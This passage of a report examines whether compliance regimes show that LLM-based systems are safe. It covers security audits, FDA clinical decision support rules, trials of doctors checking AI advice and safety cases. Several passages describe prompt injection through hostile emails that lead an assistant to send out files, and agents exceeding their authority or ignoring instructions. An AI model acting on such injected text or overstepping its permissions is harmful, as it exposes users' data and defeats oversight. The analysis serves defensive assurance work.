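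These accounts fit how companies buy software, but they are opinions and an illustration rather than a survey of buyers, and Chio's company sells tools for checking suppliers. Many large buyers also send suppliers long questionnaires, which suggests they don't consider SOC 2 sufficient. A law firm's buyer can get more from a Type II report by checking whether the system description includes the assistant and whether the report lists a control on what the assistant can do while reading outside text. If both are missing, a clean opinion has no bearing on the risk from hostile emails.

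### The allegations against Delve

The discussion so far assumes that auditors carry out the tests they report. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that many auditors had not done so for customers of Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. This problem is separate from prompt injection, because a fabricated audit could miss a database with no password as well as the hostile emails that an honest audit could miss.

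In *Delve*, DeepDelver published what it described as leaked reports and alleged that the company Delve hosted web pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the central claims that Delve fabricated audit evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Development Corporate, a consultant's blog, reports that all but one of 494 SOC 2 reports (99.8 per cent) shared identical passages, including grammatical errors.

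Delve denies the allegations. It says it does not generate the reports and, according to Inc., attributes their similarity to standard industry templates. The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Delve has left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, and one founder described the departure as "parting ways".

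The shared text is weaker evidence than the percentage makes it seem. Audit firms reuse wording, so the same clumsy sentence could appear in hundreds of honest reports. Identical system descriptions for companies with different products would be much harder to explain, as would conclusions that auditors had written before seeing any evidence. Several customers, including the software company Lovable, announced that they were moving to Delve's rivals, but they might have done so to reassure their own clients, whether or not they believed the claims. IANS points out that if certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

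Audit quality gave grounds for concern even without the allegations. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, has reported accountants' warnings that promises of "fast and easy" SOC work threaten its credibility. The main check is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. The AICPA requires this every three years for firms in its programme, so a firm that issued ten reports a week could issue about 1,500 between reviews. Lema, a security company, adds that a new firm can present itself as enrolled before anyone has reviewed its work.

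The AICPA has since told peer reviewers what risks to look for in SOC 2 work, and its ethics guidance now covers audit firms' relationships with companies that sell SOC software, including referrals and audit evidence. Referrals deserve attention because a software company that promises customers a quick report has a reason to send them to auditors who ask few questions, and those auditors have a reason to protect that source of clients.

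## Human review as a safeguard

Neither a security audit nor a set of tests can show whether an LLM's next answer will be right. Many regimes therefore require less evidence about the model if a person checks its answers. An avionics developer doesn't have to qualify an LLM that writes code if someone verifies the code. A bank can put a use of AI in a lower risk tier if an employee approves each output. Under US law, some software for doctors is not even classed as a medical device if it lets them check the basis for its advice, so its maker needs no FDA clearance and doesn't have to show the agency any tests.

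### Software that is not a device

Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software has to meet all four of the law's criteria to qualify. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The FDA issued this guidance on January 6, 2026, to replace a 2022 version, and re-issued it on January 29.

| Criterion | What the software must do | Example that fails |
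|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid analysing medical images, or signals such as a heart trace | A program that measures a tumour on a scan |
| 2 | Work from medical information about the patient, or from sources such as clinical guidelines | A risk score that uses genetic variants with no established relevance |
| 3 | Support a health professional's decision without directing it | An app that advises patients |
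| 4 | Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software | An alarm for a suspected stroke |

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are missing. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's record matches the criteria in practice guidelines, which the doctor can look up.

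The FDA recognises that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, a tendency known as automation bias. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no warning. The agency says automation bias gets worse when there is little time to think, so software for urgent decisions generally fails the fourth criterion.

### The change for radiology reports

The FDA still says software fails the third criterion if it gives one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a set of options. But since January it has not intended to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It also moved its objection to time-critical uses from the third criterion to the fourth, so those uses remain regulated even when only one option is appropriate.

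One of the new examples in the updated FDA guidance is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which the radiologist then revises and finalises. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, quoted in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, says that the 2022 version would have regulated this software and that the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases". Software that analyses the image itself still counts as a device, so the change does not apply to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts reports from X-rays.

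The distinction is sensible, because a radiologist who has just written the findings can quickly compare the draft with them. If the findings mention a 9-millimetre nodule and the draft recommends the follow-up for a 6-millimetre one, the radiologist has the information needed to notice the error. Lotter still warns that radiologists will miss some wrong recommendations. The maker is also the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and a draft that names one diagnosis won't remind the radiologist of the others.

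According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance had argued that it added conditions not in the law. Gonzalez and Newberger, in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), note that the FDA issued the replacement without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

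### Whether a doctor can review an LLM's reasons

*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that LLMs fail the fourth criterion if regulators take it seriously. An LLM's recommendation comes from a calculation that a doctor can't usefully inspect, and the model's own explanation may not describe that calculation. The model may also invent a citation, or cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

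A doctor can often judge an LLM's advice without following the calculation behind it. If an LLM recommends a lower dose because of kidney disease, the doctor can check the kidney test and the drug's label. The FDA's position allows for this kind of review. In the transcript of a March 2026 town hall, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that LLM software may meet the agency's criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review.

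A more serious weakness is that the criterion concerns what the maker intends and provides, not how often doctors check. The guidance says some makers may need to test this with users. But when someone asked at the town hall what evidence would be appropriate, the official said the FDA had no specific recommendations.

### Device-like advice despite instructions

The exemption also depends on a maker being able to keep its software within the criteria. In 2025, Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested whether instructions could keep two general-purpose LLMs, GPT-4 and Llama-3, within them. They wrote scenarios in which a clinician describes a case, asks for advice and then asks again as the case develops. They gave the models one or more examples of answers that would not count as device output under the FDA's guidance. Because an LLM's answers vary, they ran every combination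 of inputs five times.

Weissman describes the results in *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Despite the examples, the models gave device-like advice across a broad range of clinical settings, especially in emergencies. For a likely cardiac arrest, both models recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 also suggested placing an intravenous catheter.

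No replication appears to have been published, and newer models may follow such instructions more reliably. The researchers also worked from the 2022 guidance, so the FDA might now choose not to regulate some of the single recommendations that counted as device-like. The emergency advice would still fail the fourth criterion, so a maker that wants to stay within the exemption would be unwise to rely on an instruction to the LLM. Weissman also questions the guidance, because the FDA assumes that clinicians can't adequately review advice in an emergency, and because neither "time-critical emergency" nor "understanding the basis" is clearly defined.

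### Approving an action and being able to stop it

The OCC, in its terms for bank examiners, distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each output, from a human on the loop, who supervises. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may base the level of human involvement partly on the volume of work.

High volume causes problems for both approval and supervision. Suppose an agent sends 600 payments an hour. A person approving them all would have six seconds for each. If that person supervised instead and took ten minutes to notice a fault, the agent would have sent 100 payments by then. Stopping the agent would prevent further losses but wouldn't recover the money already sent. A bank could combine the two by requiring approval for large payments and supervising the small ones, as long as it can afford to lose a batch of small ones.

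### Trials of doctors checking AI advice

Most of the recent trials with LLMs involve doctors. They measure whether AI improves doctors' decisions and whether doctors catch the AI's mistakes. A regime that relies on human review mainly needs evidence on the second question.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Because the errors affected only half of their cases, the loss on those cases was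 probably nearer 28 points. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of the doctors assigned the flawed recommendations may never have seen the errors.

All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helps, but 20 hours was clearly not enough to prevent the problem.

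Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured more directly how often doctors gave in to wrong advice. Forty-six dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer and sources from CORA, an LLM-based assistant, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent across 736 decisions. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a doctor had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, the doctor abandoned the right answer in 17 of 48 decisions.

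Clinicians have accepted wrong advice in real care as well as on test questions. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an LLM adviser in 16 Kenyan clinics, where the advice was actively harmful in 7.8 per cent of encounters. Clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 59 per cent of those cases, or about 46 of every 1,000 encounters in all. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients, which suggests that many of the errors were minor or that someone corrected them later.

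### Citations and explanations

In the dermatology study, doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors whom CORA had already persuaded may have read the sources more generously. The result still raises a concern about the FDA's fourth criterion, because showing sources is an obvious way to let a doctor review the basis for a recommendation.

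Research on other kinds of explanation is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. The dermatology doctors had to decide first, so they might have deferred to the AI more often in ordinary work.

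### What a review log leaves out

Suppose a company's LLM produces 10,000 outputs a day and 1 per cent of them are wrong. Reviewers look at every output. At first they catch 80 per cent of the errors, but after some months their attention falls and they catch 40 per cent.

| | At first | Some months later |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 40 |
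| Errors that get through | 20 | 60 |

Three times as many errors now get through, but the log still shows that someone reviewed every output. It also shows half as many rejections, which a manager could easily take as a sign that the model had improved.

Such a decline is plausible because a reviewer sees 99 right answers for every wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment, without an LLM, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists, who rated 82.3 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right, rated only 45.5 per cent correctly when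 it was wrong.

The company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors. If it plants 50 a week, the reviewers in the example should catch about 40 of them at first and about 20 later, a difference too large to be due to chance. Airports test their security screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the company has to remove any that the reviewers miss before someone acts on them.

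Careful review is also expensive. Reviewing 10,000 outputs at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours, or a full day's work for more than ten people. If a manager halves the time per output to save money, a log that records only approvals will not show the change.

### Tasks that suit human review

Despite the trial results, human review may still be useful. The dermatology doctors kept their right answer in about two-thirds of the cases where CORA was wrong, and they corrected nearly five times as many of their own errors as they introduced. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the doctors and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone. The doctors may have rejected some of the AI's right answers as well as wrong ones.

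Review works best when the reviewer can check the AI's answer against independent information. A pharmacist can compare a list of medicines with the letter it came from, but a doctor who doesn't know the diagnosis has little to check the answer against. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* cites a study in which pharmacists with an LLM were about 32 per cent more successful at detecting drug-related problems than pharmacists alone. The task probably suited them because they could check each suspected problem against the patient's record.

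The reviewer also needs enough time, and a mistake should be easy to reverse. A clinic could mark each new medicine list as unconfirmed and let nobody prescribe from it until a pharmacist has compared it with the letter. The list can usually wait until the next day if the pharmacist is busy, and if the pharmacist misses something, the patient's doctor may still notice it before writing a prescription. None of this works for advice on treating a stroke, because the doctor has to act within minutes and may be unable to undo the treatment.

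## When compliance documents fail to show whether a system is safe

A log that records every approval looks the same whether reviewers catch 80 per cent of a system's errors or 40 per cent. Every entry may be accurate, but a manager can't tell from the log how many errors get through. A reader can check any compliance document for this weakness by asking whether it would look different if the system were unsafe.

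### The test in numbers

Suppose companies submit 1,000 systems for review and 200 of them are unsafe. The table compares two reviews that treat safe systems the same way.

| | Weak review | Strong review |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 784 of 800 (98%) | 784 of 800 (98%) |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 190 of 200 (95%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Chance that a system is unsafe if it passed | 190 / 974 = 19.5% | 40 / 824 = 4.9% |
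| Chance that a system is unsafe if it failed | 10 / 26 = 38% | 160 / 176 = 91% |

Without a review, a buyer who picks a system at random has a 20 per cent chance of getting an unsafe one. If the system has passed the weak review, the chance is 19.5 per cent, so the buyer learns almost nothing from the pass, even if the review took months. If it has passed the strong review, the chance is about 5 per cent.

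The calculation is easier to extend with odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of unsafe systems that pass / share of safe systems that pass)

The odds that a system is unsafe start at 0.25, or one unsafe system for every four safe ones. The weak review multiplies these odds by 0.97 and the strong review by 0.20, so it would take about 50 independent weak reviews to match one strong review. A supplier with many certificates may therefore have weaker evidence of safety than one with a single good test, especially since several auditors may have read the same policies, which would make their reviews less independent.

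These shares are hypothetical, and there appear to be no published figures for SOC 2 reports or 510(k) clearances. A regulator could estimate the real shares by submitting systems with known faults, much as a company can plant errors to test its own reviewers. The shares are also based on the assumption that reviewers actually examine the systems. If reviewers made up their results, as an anonymous writer alleged that auditors used by Delve's customers did, safe and unsafe systems would pass equally often, and the buyer's risk would stay at 20 per cent.

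### Power, the Nimrod and probative blindness

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described a general version of this problem in the 1990s. He argued that auditing had spread from company accounts to much of British public life, and that auditors often checked an organisation's own control systems instead of its work. An organisation could then do well by making itself easy to audit. In *There is no such thing as audit society*, Maltby acknowledges the "extraordinary degree of success" of Power's paper but disputes the idea of an audit society.

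Power offered an interpretation of many institutions but didn't measure how many bad ones passed their audits. His interpretation fits ISO 42001 closely, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a process for testing its AI without examining how the AI behaves. It fits the FDA's reviews less well, because the agency's reviewers read test results for the product itself.

The best-documented example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft already had a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took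 nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, as the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports.

*The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. In the same passage, he concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He was therefore criticising how people had prepared the safety case, and still believed that such work could save lives.

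A careful engineer could have found the Nimrod's fire hazard by examining the aircraft, whereas someone writing a safety case for an LLM would have to rely more on tests.

The "safe anyway" assumption carries over more directly. A company whose chatbot has run for a year without a complaint may treat assurance as a formality, though users might not notice its errors. Thirty years of flying was much better evidence, but some of it came from when the aircraft was younger. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists "ignoring of age issues" among the faults of military safety cases at the time, along with excessive length and audits that looked only at process. An LLM product's record can go out of date much faster, because the supplier may replace the model overnight.

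In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) introduced the term "probative blindness" for cases where a safety activity provides unwarranted assurance. They describe it in both past accidents and everyday safety work. It can happen without anyone lying. For example, a team can run 3,000 test conversations, find no failures and feel reassured, even though none of the conversations resembled those of the patients most at risk.

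Their historical cases can't show how common the problem is, because people investigate an activity much more closely after an accident than after a year without one. But the concept applies to AI with little change, because it is about the link between an activity and the confidence people draw from it, whatever the technology.

In a second paper, *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) conclude that experts' estimates of safety risks are not especially accurate, and that combining several experts' estimates doesn't make them more valid. Yet device makers following ISO 14971 have to estimate how likely each harm is. An infusion pump maker can correct its estimates using years of fault reports, but the maker of a new LLM product has to start with little more than opinion.

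### Five failures and four kinds of evidence

A document can help detect one failure but not another, so the table shows, for each failure, whether the evidence each regime normally calls for would change if an LLM-based system had that failure. The bank column assumes that a bank chooses to follow the SR 11-7 method, since the April 2026 guidance excludes generative AI. The avionics column covers software on board an aircraft.

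| Failure | Bank validation | Device review | Avionics assurance | Security certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Yes, if people compare enough outputs with the sources. The 2011 guidance set no minimum. | Partly. Performance tests would reveal frequent errors but could miss rare ones. | Partly. Tests against requirements could reveal it, but tracing fails for accurate and inaccurate LLMs alike. | Usually no. The compulsory SOC 2 criteria don't cover accuracy. |
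| Prompt injection | Usually no. A representative sample of ordinary documents contains no hostile text. | Partly. Security test results would change if the testers tried hostile text. | Usually no. The draft machine-learning standard leaves out information security. | Usually no. Access records look normal unless someone attacks the system. |
| Unannounced model change | Only through monitoring. The validation report describes the old model. | Usually no. The clearance file also describes the old model. | Yes. Approval covers a fixed version, and a different one would not match the records. | Usually no. The audit can leave out the supplier's controls. |
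| Agent exceeding its authority | Usually no. Validators test the model, while permissions belong to the software around it. | Partly. Tests would reveal a broken limit in ordinary software but could miss an LLM that ignores an instruction. | Yes, if a separate monitor enforces the limit, because developers can test the monitor conventionally. | Partly. An auditor could spot excessive permissions but not the misuse of legitimate ones. |
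| Uneven performance across groups | Yes, if validators separate the results by group. | Yes, on the same condition, though few public summaries describe the patients tested. | Partly. EASA asks for results across operating conditions, but developers might not list pilots' accents among them. | No. The audits concern controls, not results for different users. |

Many of the favourable answers depend on a step that the rules leave to the company. Two banks could write validation reports with identical headings when only one had tested its summariser in a way that would reveal invented criminal convictions. A buyer or examiner therefore has to check how many summaries people read and how they chose them.

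The avionics column also shows that a strict rule can be uninformative. At the upper software levels, no neural network can meet DO-178C's traceability objectives in the usual way, so a regulator learns nothing about a particular network from its failure to meet them.

### Paperwork that predicts nothing

An inventory of AI tools doesn't show whether the tools are safe, but it can greatly reduce the damage when something goes wrong. Suppose a supplier's update makes a bank's payment agents send two wrong payments an hour. With an up-to-date inventory and a named owner for each agent, the bank might stop them all within an hour, after two wrong payments. If it took three days to find them, they would have sent 144.

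Incident records help people connect events that look trivial on their own. If three clinics each find one medicine missing from a list, each may put it down to chance, but someone who sees all three reports might notice that the supplier had changed its model the day before. The power to stop a launch is useful because even an excellent test has no effect if nobody has to act on the result, as with the coffee-ordering agent in Singapore.

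The informativeness test also does not count the repairs companies make before a review. If developers made half of the 200 unsafe systems safe to pass the review, the share of unsafe systems would fall from 20 to 10 per cent, even if the review then passed almost every system. Defenders of security audits can reasonably credit audits with some of this effect. But developers mostly fix what they expect an auditor to examine, so preparing for a SOC 2 report will probably improve password rules more than resistance to hostile emails.

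Evidence about audits in other fields is mixed. Gelderen (2017) reports that hospital boards considered internal audits effective for finding patient safety problems and changing policy. The auditors' interviews and site visits could pick up "soft signals", such as poor communication between staff, but the boards complained that the written reports left these out. The study measured the boards' opinions but not harm to patients.

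Ben Hutchinson's research on workplace safety audits was less favourable. Bateman summarises it on the forum of the New Zealand magazine Safeguard, saying the audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that precede a disaster and served more as a source of comfort. Both findings can be true, since an audit can find many ordinary problems and still miss the one that later causes a death.

### Process standards and software faults

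The rules for conventional software assume that a disciplined process produces fewer faults. Some of the best-known evidence concerns the Capability Maturity Model, which rates an organisation's software processes from level 1, largely improvised, to level 5, continually measured and improved. In 1997, Michael Diaz and Joseph Sligo reported on 34 projects at Motorola. Level 2 projects had 890 defects per million lines of assembly-equivalent code, compared with 126 for level 5 projects. In 2000, Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter studied 30 products from one information technology company and also found that products built with more mature processes had higher quality.

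A sevenfold difference is hard to dismiss, but neither study assigned projects to a process at random, so the more disciplined teams may also have had better engineers or easier work. A team that changes its process may also change how it counts defects. Each study covered a single company, and a defect count is a poor measure of harm, since one wrong dose can do more harm than a hundred misaligned buttons.

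For an LLM-based system, this evidence supports applying process standards to the ordinary code around the model, such as the code that limits payments or switches off an assistant's tools. It gives much weaker reason to expect that a well-documented training process will produce fewer confabulations. A useful study would compare the measured error rates of products from companies with and without ISO 42001 certificates, but there doesn't seem to be one.

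### Safety cases and AMLAS

The main alternative to a checklist is a properly made safety case. The developer starts with a claim about the product, breaks it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each one, and explains why that evidence is enough. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965. Developers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate boxes for claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. Developers continued to make safety cases after the loss of the Nimrod, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had one in this notation.

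The University of York adapted the method to machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a process and reusable argument patterns. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account, following a hypothetical road-sign detector for a self-driving car through six stages.

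Developers first define the component's role and the hazards it could contribute to, such as a missed stop sign that sends the car into a junction at speed. They turn the car's safety requirements into requirements for the detector, then justify the training data and the training method. Next they verify the model on cases it hasn't seen, and finally they show that it still works when installed in the car. If a later stage reveals a problem, they go back to an earlier one. The stages resemble EASA's learning assurance, but AMLAS also requires a written argument that connects them.

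A car's detector, tested in fog, is an example of what the argument adds. The developers claim that the detector meets its accuracy requirement in fog, and they test it on images with increasingly thick fog. In an illustrative result, accuracy falls below the requirement once the fog passes 0.5 on their scale, so the claim holds only if the car won't be driven in thicker fog in normal operation. The developers also have to argue that the test images are sufficient, that the test computer resembles the one in the car, and that the verification was independent of development. A reviewer can challenge any of these separately. The evidence also passes the informativeness test, because a worse detector would fail in thinner fog.

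Researchers have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis and to one that raises wildfire alerts. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a paper from outside York, applies it to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and explains that the process produces 34 items of safety evidence. Developers also used AMLAS for a prostate cancer tool, but missed a hazard that emerged in clinical use. The tool could correctly classify tissue as cancerous but mark too little of it. They reopened their original hazard analysis, as developers maintaining a safety case after release should.

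These examples show that people can carry out the process, but not that it makes products safer than other methods would. Better evidence may be hard to get, because companies share their safety case data only when they have to, according to a speaker on The Safety of Work podcast episode *Are safety cases an impending crisis?*. Paterson and colleagues list precise safety metrics and the justification of data among the open questions, and they say their work mainly concerns traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than LLMs.

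The basic structure can still apply to an LLM-based system, especially if ordinary software provides most of the protection. This is part of a hypothetical safety case for the law firm's email assistant, with an extra column for results that would defeat each claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile email cannot make the assistant send a file | Tests showing that its tools stay off while it reads text from outsiders | One test email that gets a file out |
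| The testers tried the routes open to a real attacker | A list of attempts, including some by an outside team | An untried route, such as a calendar invitation |
| The product in use matches the one tested | Daily checks of the model version and tool settings | A mismatch |
| The firm would notice a successful attack | Drills in which testers send out harmless dummy files | A drill that nobody reports |

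The second claim can never be settled permanently, because attackers keep finding new routes of attack. This is one way security differs from safety. Even so, Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017) concluded that creating such a case for security appears compatible with typical evaluation processes. They also expected it to help with training and to help an organisation remember why it made its decisions.

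### Arguments written to order

An obvious objection to safety cases is that the Nimrod had one too. The company selling a product usually chooses the claims and the evidence, so it can argue for whatever conclusion it needs. A clear diagram may make a bad argument more persuasive. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and argued that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

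Feakins and colleagues defend safety cases but find similar faults in those proposed for the most capable AI models. One published template links the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly to evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They also complain that most of this work tries to show that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash.

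A safety case should begin before release and continue after it, but the comparison with aircraft is harder to apply to LLMs. An engineer can explain how a thicker blade helps an engine survive a bird strike, while a developer who removes dangerous material from the training data still has to test the model to find out what it learned. Records of careful training decisions could easily become another set of documents that look the same for safe and unsafe models.

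Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove safety. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. Some AI researchers have since proposed writing two arguments, one that the system is safe and one that it is not. This would cost more, but it resembles the effective challenge that bank supervisors ask for, provided whoever writes the second argument has no stake in the launch and can delay it.

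Reviewers can also agree which results would defeat the argument before anyone runs the tests, so that the author can't explain away a bad result afterwards. That wouldn't help with a danger the argument omits, which was the Nimrod's main problem. Haddon-Cave's list of faults includes a lack of "vital operator input", and people who use a system every day may know of hazards that its designers missed. For the email assistant, those people are the lawyers and their secretaries, who may know that clients often send contracts as attachments from personal accounts.
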